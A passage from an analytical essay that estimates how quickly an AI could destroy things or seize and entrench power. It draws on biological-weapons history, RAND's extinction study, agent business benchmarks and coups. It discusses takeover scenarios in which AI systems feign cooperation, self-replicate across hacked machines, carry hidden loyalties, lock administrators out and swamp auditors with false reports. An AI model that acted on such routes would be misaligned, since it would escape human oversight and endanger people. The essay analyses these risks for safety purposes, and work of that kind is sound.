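- five years, from its first attempts at weapons of mass killing.

The two-day figure is misleading because the cult already had the people, knowledge and materials it needed. It acted in a hurry because it expected police raids. The authorities had also missed earlier signs. In the summer of 1993, people in Tokyo's Kameido district complained about a foul smell from a building the cult owned, but investigators learned only after the 1995 arrests that it had come from an attempted biological attack.

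Aum's failures show that money and scientific training did not guarantee success in the early 1990s. They are much weaker evidence that a group would fail if it could ask an AI system for help whenever an experiment went wrong.

### A trial of novices with AI help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the best direct test of such help. Language models had already outscored experts on written tests about laboratory work, but earlier studies of practical work were short or had no more than ten participants. This trial randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse with either mid-2025 AI models or ordinary internet access.

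In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The trial therefore gives no sign that the models made completion more likely, but the numbers are too small to exclude a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

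Completing one sequence of tasks over a summer also falls far short of producing and using a weapon. The low completion rate in both groups suggests that physical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025. No equivalent trial with 2026 models was publicly known in October 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how much current models can help.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which count on it as an obstacle may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb.

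The example shows that a determined person without a specialist's training can sometimes succeed, but not how often. This matters because one success may be enough. Aum also succeeded with chemicals but failed with living organisms, which require different work.

A contagious disease is also unusual because most of the harm comes after the final act. A release might take minutes, while an epidemic spreads over weeks or months. The World Health Organization learned of the first cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, about ten weeks later. Isolation and treatment can't reverse deaths that have already happened, but they can still prevent later ones. Defenders have no comparable period to limit the damage after a missile lands.

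### RAND's study of human extinction

Killing every human being is much harder than causing a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses part of the same point as

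$$\text{civilisational collapse} \not\Rightarrow \text{human extinction}$$

An AI that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another way to reach the survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out. This affects how long extinction would take, because a small group unable to have children could live for decades.

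In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their findings at length.

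| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed |
| Engineered pathogens | Cannot rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Secret production on an enormous scale |

Vermeer points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000 of 8.1 billion people alive, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994%. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could approach complete lethality, but the AI would still have to find the people who had isolated themselves.

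According to the RAND team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer's article doesn't estimate how many years the effort would take, but two of the requirements suggest it would be long. The AI has to hide its actions until it succeeds, and keep going after society starts to collapse, when the power stations and data centres it relies on may be failing. It would therefore need robots or some other way to maintain its equipment before a pandemic killed the technicians.

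Vermeer estimates that the heating scenario would take a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. Producing 300 megatons in ten years, for example, would mean making about 82,000 tonnes every day without inspectors recognising what was happening. The warming would then take more time. Faster planning could shorten the time needed to design the factories, but somebody or something would still have to build and supply them.

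The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects that RAND studied the wrong sequence of events. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI would first gain control over people and could then cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. It compares this with the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000.

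The objection is valid against any estimate that treats mass killing as the first step. It makes extinction easier to cause, but not necessarily faster. Germany had spent years building the forces that invaded the Netherlands, and the bombing came on the fifth day of the invasion. In the Observatory's account, the slow part is gaining control rather than preparing a weapon.

### The sudden strike

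Other writers think a much more capable AI could complete the preparation quickly and unnoticed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI, which improves its own abilities, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and then acts openly. The AI might begin the open phase by activating weapons it has already placed around the world and killing everyone.

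Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, gives a similar example in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). In it, an AI persuades or pays people to help it make microscopic machines that copy themselves. The machines spread unnoticed, then kill everyone "within the same second". Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do and expects a real one to find a better method.

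These scenarios meet some of RAND's obstacles by assumption. If the weapon is already everywhere, isolated communities offer no protection and the AI needs no later campaign to find survivors. Self-replication also removes the need for enormous factories. If a machine doubled in number every hour and never ran short of material or energy, 100 hours would give

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

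copies of the original. At one doubling a day, the same growth would take more than three months. But the calculation begins with a working machine, and nobody has built one that can do what Yudkowsky describes. The main question is how long an AI would need to design and make the first.

Suppose a secret programme would take human experts five years, with four spent on design and analysis and one spent waiting for experiments and deliveries. An AI that did the intellectual work 100 times as fast would cut the four years to about 15 days, but the programme would still last just over a year. To finish in a month, the AI would also have to eliminate about 96% of the waiting.

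Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent system would need far fewer experiments. He points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play it millions of times. A new machine or organism has to work in the real world, and it may fail there because of a detail the simulation left out.

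Biology provides better support for his view. AlphaFold, an AI system, can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, where determining it might once have taken months or years of laboratory work. A good prediction can therefore replace some slow experiments, so the waiting time in today's programmes is not a fixed physical minimum. However, researchers still have to make and test the proteins they want to use, and a new medicine still takes years to develop.

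Even some stories about very capable AI allow years for preparation. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as fiction by a group of forecasters in 2025, AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030, about three years after AI systems first turn against their developers. The AI spends part of that time gaining people's trust and expanding an economy run by robots, which includes building the machines that would replace human maintainers. Hindustan Times' summary of the scenario, *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, instead dates the extermination to the mid-2030s.

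In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer calls all such forecasts "prophecies" and objects that each depends on critical assumptions nobody can test. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's timing, which assumes abilities no existing system has shown. It also applies to confident claims that such harms would take a long time, since nobody knows how many physical experiments a far more capable AI would need.

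Bostrom's strike also depends on nobody recognising the preparation, whether it lasts a month or ten years. The Ukrainian electricity companies missed intruders for months, and Tokyo residents noticed Aum's failed attack without knowing what it was. A worldwide programme would involve more suppliers, more shipments and more people who might ask questions. A faster AI would finish sooner and give those people less time to understand what they had seen.

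## Gaining resources and entrenching power: months or years

The Existential Risk Observatory expects an AI to gain control over people before it kills anyone. Gaining lasting control usually involves four stages, and their speeds differ so much that a single time estimate for the whole process would be misleading.

| Stage | What changes | Time in the cases below | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
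| Acquiring resources | Who holds money, computing power and equipment | Minutes for a theft, months or years for a business | Profits, costs and the size of the market |
| Gaining influence | Whose wishes other people take into account | Months to years | Other people's decisions and legal procedures |
| Seizing control | Who gives the orders | Seconds to days | Whether others obey |
| Entrenching control | Whether anyone can still remove the person or system in charge | About 18 months to ten years | How quickly rivals, courts and elections lose their force |

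Some people can skip the early stages. A general who plans a coup already commands soldiers, and a chief executive already controls the company's money. An AI agent that starts with only a small bank account would have to go through all four stages.

### Growth by doubling

Suppose an agent reinvests everything it earns and its money doubles at a regular interval $t_d$. The time it needs to grow from a starting sum $W_0$ to a target $W$ is

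$$t = t_d \times \log_2\left(\frac{W}{W_0}\right)$$

Growing $10,000 into $10 billion takes about 20 doublings. The agent would need 20 weeks if its money doubled every week, 20 months if it doubled every month, and 20 years if it doubled every year. After ten doublings it would have only about $10 million, so someone watching its accounts at that point might see a successful small business and no threat.

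A constant rate is unrealistic over such a range. At one doubling a week, $10,000 would grow to exceed the annual output of the world economy in 34 weeks. Even to reach $10 billion at that rate, the agent would have to make more than $5 billion in the last week, and few markets could supply that much profit so quickly. If its money doubled weekly up to $10 million and monthly after that, reaching $10 billion would take about a year.

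Costs also slow growth, because an agent can reinvest only what is left after paying them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent might fund and copy itself. To keep running, the agent's expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model and renting computers, and it would copy itself only after saving enough to pay for another place to run. Because an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, the design relies on cryptocurrency, which limits what the agent can buy and from whom.

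Theft does not follow the doubling formula. The Bybit attackers took about $1.5 billion within minutes, after 17 days of preparation. An investor starting with $10,000 would need about 17 doublings to reach that sum. But stolen money is harder to use than earned money, because investigators can trace it and exchanges can refuse it. A thief who needs factories or employees also has to find people willing to accept the money.

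### What agents have earned so far

Business simulations give some idea of how fast current agents can make money. In the best known, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the original version took roughly 2,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the newer version, reports that a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and some suppliers try to cheat it.

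GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026 with an average of $15,514.70 at the end of the simulated year, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, which is almost five doublings, or one every 74 days. At that rate, 20 doublings would take about four years. Andon Labs estimates, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that a good human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, which is seven doublings, or one every 52 days.

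Neither rate could continue for long, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. The result is better evidence that an agent can run a small business over thousands of messages than that it could build a large one.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder simulation that gives one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. It bases customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. Four of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, finished below a simple rule-based program for managing stock. The agents struggled to work out which actions were possible, avoid excess stock and use experience to make better decisions.

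*AutoVend* also shows delays that a better model could not remove. An order takes three days to reach the warehouse, staff fill the machines only on working days, and each visit costs 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues assume that snacks sell for at least twice what they cost, so in principle the agent could double its money within a few days of spending it on snacks. But the 20 machines hold only 4,000 items between them. Once they are full, the agent can't keep doubling its money without adding machines, and the owner of each new site has to agree.

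Simulated days also pass as soon as the agent finishes its work, while an agent running a real shop has to wait for each day to pass. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which also runs Vending-Bench, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees.

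Five months later, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about the same on running the AI. Rent alone would come to $37,500 over those five months. The agent also priced a book at $48 that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow employment law.

The shop is only one experiment, and its founders say they care more about learning what the agent can handle than about making a profit. Still, it lost money, and at that rate it would never reach $10 billion. None of this evidence supports a doubling every week, or even every month, but it doesn't rule one out for a more capable system in a better business, such as software or financial trading, where the agent would not have to wait for deliveries.

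An agent could also gain computing power without paying for it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model broke into a test machine and installed a working copy of itself, which did the same to another machine, and so on through three machines. If every copy made one more each week, the number of copies would grow by the same doubling formula. Copying could also help an agent entrench itself, because stopping it would mean disabling every copy. But each machine's owner may notice, and a large model needs expensive hardware that few people leave unattended.

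### Turning money into influence

How fast money can buy influence depends on how fast other people agree to sell it. Elon Musk began buying Twitter shares on 31 January 2022, agreed to buy the whole company for about $44 billion on 25 April, and completed the purchase on 27 October, dismissing the senior executives the same day. The process took nearly nine months even though most of the money was available from the start. Part of the delay came from his own attempt to withdraw, and part from financing, a shareholder vote and regulators.

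Gaining political influence tends to take longer because elections and appointments follow a schedule. An agent could write a million letters in an afternoon, but it could not bring forward an election due in three years. It might persuade or bribe people who already hold office, which avoids the wait but adds the risk that one of them reports it.

An AI gains influence fastest when people give it authority. Luna's owners made it a manager and gave it control of the shop's bank account, staff schedule and security cameras. If companies and governments do the same on a large scale, an agent may begin an episode with influence that would take a person years to gain.

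### Seizing control of a state

Plotters who are ready can seize a government in less than a day. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh attributes this to how soldiers choose sides. Most want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, usually by taking over a broadcasting station and announcing that they already control the country. If enough officers believe the announcement, they go along with it, and the plotters gain the control they claimed. Singh based his account partly on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana. He also found that coups led by the most senior officers succeeded more often than those led from lower ranks.

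The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because its leaders did not create that impression. On 19 August they announced that they had taken power, but Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, defied them from the top of a tank, and Soviet television showed it. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

Planning a coup takes longer and is much harder to measure. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's 2011 dataset lists 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, almost exactly half of which succeeded. It counts only overt attempts, so it does not record abandoned plots or how long successful plotters had prepared. Plotters must find allies without alerting anyone loyal to the government, so they have to approach people one at a time. Rushing these approaches increases the chance of betrayal.

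Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That is a sensible test of whether the seizure worked, but holding power for a week is little evidence that the new rulers are secure. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba took power in a coup in January 2022 and lost it to another officer eight months later.

### How long entrenchment takes

To entrench their position, rulers have to weaken everyone who could remove them, such as courts, parliaments, rival officers, journalists and voters. Nazi Germany is one of the fastest examples in a large modern state:

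- on 30 January 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor
- on 24 March, 53 days later, a law took effect that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament
- on 14 July, the government made the Nazi party the only legal party
- on 2 August 1934, Hindenburg died and Hitler took over the president's powers.

Hitler took 18 months to consolidate power. The process began with a single signature, but the president, the army and the courts could still have resisted in the early weeks. Hitler also already had years of party organisation and hundreds of thousands of paramilitary supporters behind him, so treating 18 months as the minimum assumes a great deal of preparation. Afterwards, only defeat in a world war removed the regime.

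Elected leaders usually move more slowly because they keep some of the rules in place. Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999 and ended term limits by referendum ten years later, in February 2009, after losing an earlier referendum on the same question.

V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that scores countries on how democratic they are, calls a sustained decline in a country's score an episode of autocratization. An episode normally requires a total fall of at least 0.1 on its main index, which runs from 0 to 1. A military takeover can cause such a fall in one year, while a country whose score drops by 0.01 a year would take ten. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg (2019) found that recent declines mostly happen gradually and behind a legal façade, whereas sudden takeovers played a larger part in the past.

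Many of these declines are later reversed. Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem reported in 2025 that democracy recovered after 52% of the autocratization episodes since 1900, and after 73% of those in the last 30 years. In nine out of ten recoveries, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it. In Poland, for example, the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and brought much of the judiciary under political control, but voters ended its majority eight years later.

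These cases come from human politics. They give a realistic range for a person or group that needs many others to cooperate, but they are a weaker guide to a ruler who doesn't need that cooperation.

### How AI might shorten a coup

In the past, even a dictator needed soldiers to enforce orders and officials to carry them out, and some of these people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader may need only a handful of supporters. AXRP's interview with Davidson about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), introduces the danger as people using AI to seize power, rather than an AI seizing it for itself.

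The paper identifies three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, for example if a president ordered the military to build them to obey him personally. A developer could hide secret loyalties in them, which they might pass on when they help build later models. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into computer networks.

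Exclusive access to AI systems would mainly shorten planning, since thousands of them could do work that would otherwise require recruiting experts, any of whom might reveal the plot. AI forces that obey one person would remove the uncertainty that Singh describes, because the plotters would no longer have to convince wavering officers that they would win. The same systems could then speed up entrenchment by watching opponents and replacing officials who resign or refuse.

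Someone might plant a secret loyalty in a model during training, years before a coup, and wait for governments to adopt systems built on it. Seizing power might then take minutes. As with nuclear missiles, an adversary would use equipment that a state had spent years building for its own purposes.

These arguments about how many people a coup needs do not establish how many days it would take. That would depend largely on how far armies and ministries had handed decisions to AI before the attempt. Human soldiers would offer some resistance to even a very capable planner. Opponents and auditors would also have AI systems, unless one group had kept the best ones for itself. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing access among several parties, checking models for hidden loyalties, and building military AI that refuses to help with a coup.

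### What the takeover scenarios say about time

Other writers describe AI systems that take power for themselves. Most of their scenarios give no duration for the takeover, though people often cite them as if they gave a date.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could defeat people without being much cleverer than them, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky uses AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to train a system that can do the same intellectual work as a person. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

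A population of that size would largely skip the slow growth from $10,000, because people would already have built and paid for its computers. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems behave well while companies spread them through the economy. They then obtain one or more protected sites, which he calls "AI headquarters", perhaps by paying or threatening people to rent property for them. There they make money, develop weapons and build robots, and they attack only when they expect to win.

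The year in his calculation is how long the copies could run on that amount of computing, not how long a takeover would take. He thinks the AI systems might gather resources quickly, but says it is hard to know how quickly. He considers the objection that people could switch off the servers, and answers that the systems would find property safe from shutdown. He also considers the objection that people would see warning signs, and answers that civil wars show how suddenly open fighting can start after a period of quiet. Having many copies would speed up planning and research much more than factory construction.

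*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story, beginning in early 2025, in which an AI's development and takeover together take two years. The AI, called U3, improves through repeated rounds of training, automates research at the company that built it, and secretly develops goals of its own. Competition leads people to ignore the warning signs, and U3 gains covert control of the company's infrastructure. The two-year timeline is a premise chosen to show that a short timeline can be made plausible, not a measurement of how long any step would take.

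Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a slower path in *What failure looks like*. Training rewards AI systems for results that are easy to measure, such as reported crime or profit, and these measures gradually stop matching what people care about. Companies learn to manipulate customers, and police forces learn to suppress complaints. People keep getting richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

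The second half of his account describes a faster loss of control. Some systems may seek influence for its own sake and gain it by being useful. Society comes to depend on them until it could no longer recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a series of failures and a "rapid phase transition" in which people lose control altogether. People could also lose control without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order one day and the automated system ignored it.

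Christiano gives no length for either part. A later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), gives a rough pace for the slow part. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI systems already run factories, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war before the catastrophe begins. He says that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would not take very long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings, or ten years. He offers the doubling rate as an illustration, and adds that if every deep-learning system of 2023 had turned on people at once, people would probably have been fine.

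*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently reduces what humanity can achieve. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which weaken institutions until a triggering event causes a collapse they can't recover from.

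In an accumulative catastrophe, the final act may be small, and no single agent need have prepared for it. The damage that makes it possible comes from many unrelated systems, possibly over decades. This makes the minimum time hard to apply, because it depends on the state of society when the count begins. If institutions are already fragile, an agent might cause a collapse with one action that would have done little ten years earlier. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so her account cannot show how close a society is to one.

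A decisive event may also need years of preparation, as in the sudden strikes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine. The two terms describe the shape of the catastrophe, not how long it takes.

| Scenario | Time given | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes | About a year of running time for several hundred million copies | Argued from estimates of computing cost; no time given for the takeover |
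| Clymer | About two years from early 2025 | Stipulated by the story |
| Gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* | None | Argued as a process, without dates |
| Growth of AI's economic role in the talk by Christiano | About ten years at one doubling a year | An illustrative rate |
| Accumulative collapse in Kasirzadeh | None | Defined by thresholds and a trigger |

None of these scenarios provides a measured minimum time. The historical cases are better evidence of how long people take to entrench power, while the scenarios give reasons why an AI might not face the same delays.

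### When control changes hands in one act

Power can also change hands in seconds. If one password, order or vote controls an institution, whoever can use it can take over without first building up money or followers. The institution has already done the preparation, so only the time for access and the final act remains in the minimum-time formula.

In 2008, Terry Childs, an engineer who had built San Francisco's main computer network, refused to hand over its administrator passwords, which only he had. The network kept running, but nobody else could manage it for 12 days. The city regained control because it had power over Childs: the police arrested him, and he eventually gave the passwords to the mayor. An AI agent with full administrator rights could lock out every other administrator within minutes by changing their passwords. Staff could switch off the computer the agent runs on, but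 they might lose the passwords and have to rebuild part of the network.

An order took effect almost as quickly in South Korea. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and soldiers went to the parliament building. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in and voted at about 1 a.m. to demand that he lift it. He ended it at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after the declaration. Many soldiers had moved slowly or avoided using force. Four months later, the constitutional court removed him from office.

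A company's board can transfer control with a few votes. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, with immediate effect. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days, and most of the board's members had left.

The fastest case was an April 2022 attack on Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. Beanstalk let people vote in proportion to their holdings, and a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal after one day. The attacker submitted a proposal that would give them the project's funds. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, gained the required majority, passed the proposal and repaid the loan. The attacker held the majority only during that transaction, but the project permanently lost about $182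 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

In the cases of Childs, Yoon and OpenAI's board, people could reverse the change because they had kept some power. Courts could give orders, police could make an arrest, soldiers could hesitate and employees could resign. Their chance of getting back what they had lost, $R_H(s; G)$ in the notation used earlier for the minimum number of actions, fell when control changed hands but stayed well above zero. It approaches zero only when the new controller no longer depends on any of these people. Changing every password in a ministry does not end that dependence, because the government still owns the building, pays the staff and can disconnect the machines.

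Delegation to AI could weaken these protections. If automated systems had guarded the South Korean parliament and carried out the president's order immediately, lawmakers might not have reached the chamber to vote. Christiano's case of the ignored military order is more serious, because any attempt to regain control would rely on the same systems that had failed to follow the order. A society could lose power irreversibly in one act, but only after it had put AI systems in charge of its police, armed forces and essential services and left people without any independent way to shut those systems down.

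## Is destruction systematically faster than gaining power?

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while Hitler took 18 months to consolidate power. This is limited evidence that destruction is faster than gaining power, because the two cases differ in almost everything else. The agent already held a token that allowed the deletion, and its target was one small company's database. Hitler began without full control of the army or the courts, and his target was a country of about 65 million people.

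A fair comparison uses the same agent, the same standing access and a target of the same scale. For an agent $a$ that starts with access $s$, let $T_D(a,s,X)$ be the minimum time it needs to put the target $X$ beyond repair. Let $T_P(a,s,X)$ be the minimum time it needs to gain control of $X$ that nobody else can remove. If destruction is systematically faster, then

$$T_D(a,s,X) < T_P(a,s,X)$$

for nearly all targets and starting positions. A few odd exceptions would not matter much, but the claim would be misleading if it failed for a whole class of important targets, such as governments.

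Arguments about AI risk often assume that destruction is systematically faster than gaining power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case for existential risk from AI in order to criticise it, describes two routes to disaster. A superhuman AI either destroys humanity rapidly or gradually gains control of the future by accumulating power and resources. These routes also differ in outcome. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and calls it implausible that everyone would then almost certainly die.

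### Most changes to a working system break it

The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted by Today in Science History, writes that however many ways there are of being alive, there are "vastly more ways of being dead". Machines likewise have far more ways to be broken than to work. Suppose a machine has ten dials with ten positions each and works at only one of the 10 billion combinations. Turning any one dial breaks it. If the dials were scrambled, someone trying combinations blindly would need about five billion attempts on average to get it working again.

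Gould argues in *The Great Asymmetry* (1998) that people can only build complex systems step by step but can destroy them in a tiny fraction of the time. He begins with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whom the French revolutionary authorities guillotined in 1794. The mathematician Lagrange remarked that it took only an instant to cut off Lavoisier's head, but France might not produce another like it in a century. Gould's other examples include the burning of London and the death of the last of New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds that had taken millions of years to evolve.

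The moa example covers only the blow that killed the last bird. Hunters first had to kill all the others, which probably took a century or more, though that is still very short compared with millions of years.

This argument supports less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, an agent that knows what it is doing does not search blindly. If the machine showed when each dial was in the right position, an operator would need only about 55 attempts to restore it. Second, and more importantly, Gould compares destroying something with creating it, whereas someone who seizes power takes over a system that already works, much as the new owner of a factory takes over its machines.

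### Essential parts and redundant copies

A better argument starts from the number of things that have to go right. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one type of component, a seal called an O-ring, failed.

Suppose an agent needs to secure ten parts of an institution, such as its payroll, communications and guards, and has a 90% chance with each. If the results are independent, its chance of securing all ten is

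$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A saboteur with the same 90% chance at each part has to break only one. The chance of breaking at least one is

$$1 - 0.1^{10} = 0.9999999999$$

Even a clumsy saboteur with a 10% chance at each part would succeed 65% of the time.

The difference in time depends on whether the saboteur and the power-seeker work on the parts one at a time or all at once. Suppose each attempt takes a day and they can repeat failed attempts. Working on one part at a time, the saboteur needs 1.1 days on average and the power-seeker needs 11.1. If each sends ten agents to work on all ten parts at once, the saboteur almost always finishes in one day and the power-seeker in about 1.8. Parallel work removes most of the difference if a failed attempt does not alert anyone.

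The calculation also assumes that breaking one part ruins the whole system. Many systems have spare parts or copies, so the saboteur has to break several. The table gives the chance of destroying a ten-part system when the saboteur makes one independent attempt at each part.

| What the system needs to survive | 50% chance of breaking each part | 90% chance of breaking each part |
|---|---|---|
| All ten parts | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
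| Any five parts | 38% | 99.8% |
| Any one part | 0.1% | 35% |

A saboteur who must delete all ten complete copies of a database, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, because $0.5^{10} = 1/1024$. The 35% in the last row matches the power-seeker's figure because here the saboteur also needs ten successes out of ten. A thief who only wants to read the data needs access to one copy, so redundancy that protects against deletion makes disclosure easier.

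The time needed also depends on how quickly the owner repairs the damage. If the saboteur attacks the remaining copies again each day and nobody intervenes, all ten will be gone in about five days on average. If the owner uses any surviving copy to restore the others overnight, the saboteur has to destroy all ten on the same day, which takes 1,024 days on average. If the owner restores the copies only once a week, the saboteur will probably destroy all ten before they can be restored.

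These figures depend heavily on the copies being independent. If there is a 5% chance that one password opens all ten copies, the chance of total loss is at least 5%, about 50 times the figure for independent copies. UniSuper's duplicates in two regions gave no protection because one deletion removed both.

### Power has to last, and other people have to accept it

Deleted data stays deleted without further effort, but a ruler has to keep other people from taking power back. If opponents have a 2% chance of removing a ruler each month, the ruler has about a 9% chance of lasting ten years. A 90% chance of lasting that long requires a monthly risk below 0.1%. Entrenchment consists mostly of getting the risk that low, which is why it takes so much longer than a coup.

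Part of this difference comes from requiring both outcomes to be irreversible. Gaining power would look much faster if we compared a permanent deletion with a temporary seizure of power. Temporary control may also be enough to cause permanent harm. For example, an intruder who controls a company's server for an hour could publish its customers' medical records.

Destruction, like power, can take continued effort to maintain. Anyone who wants to eliminate a movement or a species has to keep finding the survivors and stopping them from recovering until none are left.

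Gaining power also takes time because it usually requires other people to cooperate or be defeated, whereas an agent can delete a database without recruiting anybody. Suppose a plotter has to win over 20 officials, approaches one a week, and runs a 5% risk each time that the official reports the plot. Recruitment would take almost five months, with a 64% chance that at least one official reports the plot.

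People can use those months to react only if they have time to examine what is happening. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models can write plausible but false reports of software flaws in seconds, while human experts spend hours or days reviewing them. An agent that wrote one report every ten seconds would produce 8,640 a day, which would take nearly 26,000 hours to review at three hours each. An agent could use the same method to exhaust the auditors and officials who might otherwise notice a slow gain in power.

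Large-scale destruction also requires cooperation. Aum Shinrikyo needed scientists, buildings and suppliers, and RAND's study lists the ability to persuade or deceive people among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. The argument that destruction is faster than gaining power because it requires less cooperation is therefore much stronger for deleting a database than for destroying a city.

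### The same access for both

Destruction and gaining power can take the same time when both start with the same access. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can destroy the money by sending it to an address that nobody can use, or keep it by sending it to its own address. Each takes one transfer, and the owner can't cancel either. Examples in which destruction looks faster usually assume that the destroyer already has access while the power-seeker still has to get it.

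An agent with an administrator's account at a cloud provider can delete all the data or lock out every other administrator in minutes. The data loss is permanent if the deletion also removes the backups, but a locked-out company can prove its identity to the provider and get the account back. The agent can therefore gain control about as quickly as it can destroy the data, but it does not entrench that control.

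If the agent has to break in first, it spends the same time gaining access whether it aims to destroy or to gain power. The agents at Hugging Face spent roughly three days gaining administrative access. If deleting everything had then taken 10 minutes and locking everyone out had taken 30, the total times would have differed by less than half a percent. Defenders would have almost the same time to interrupt either attack.

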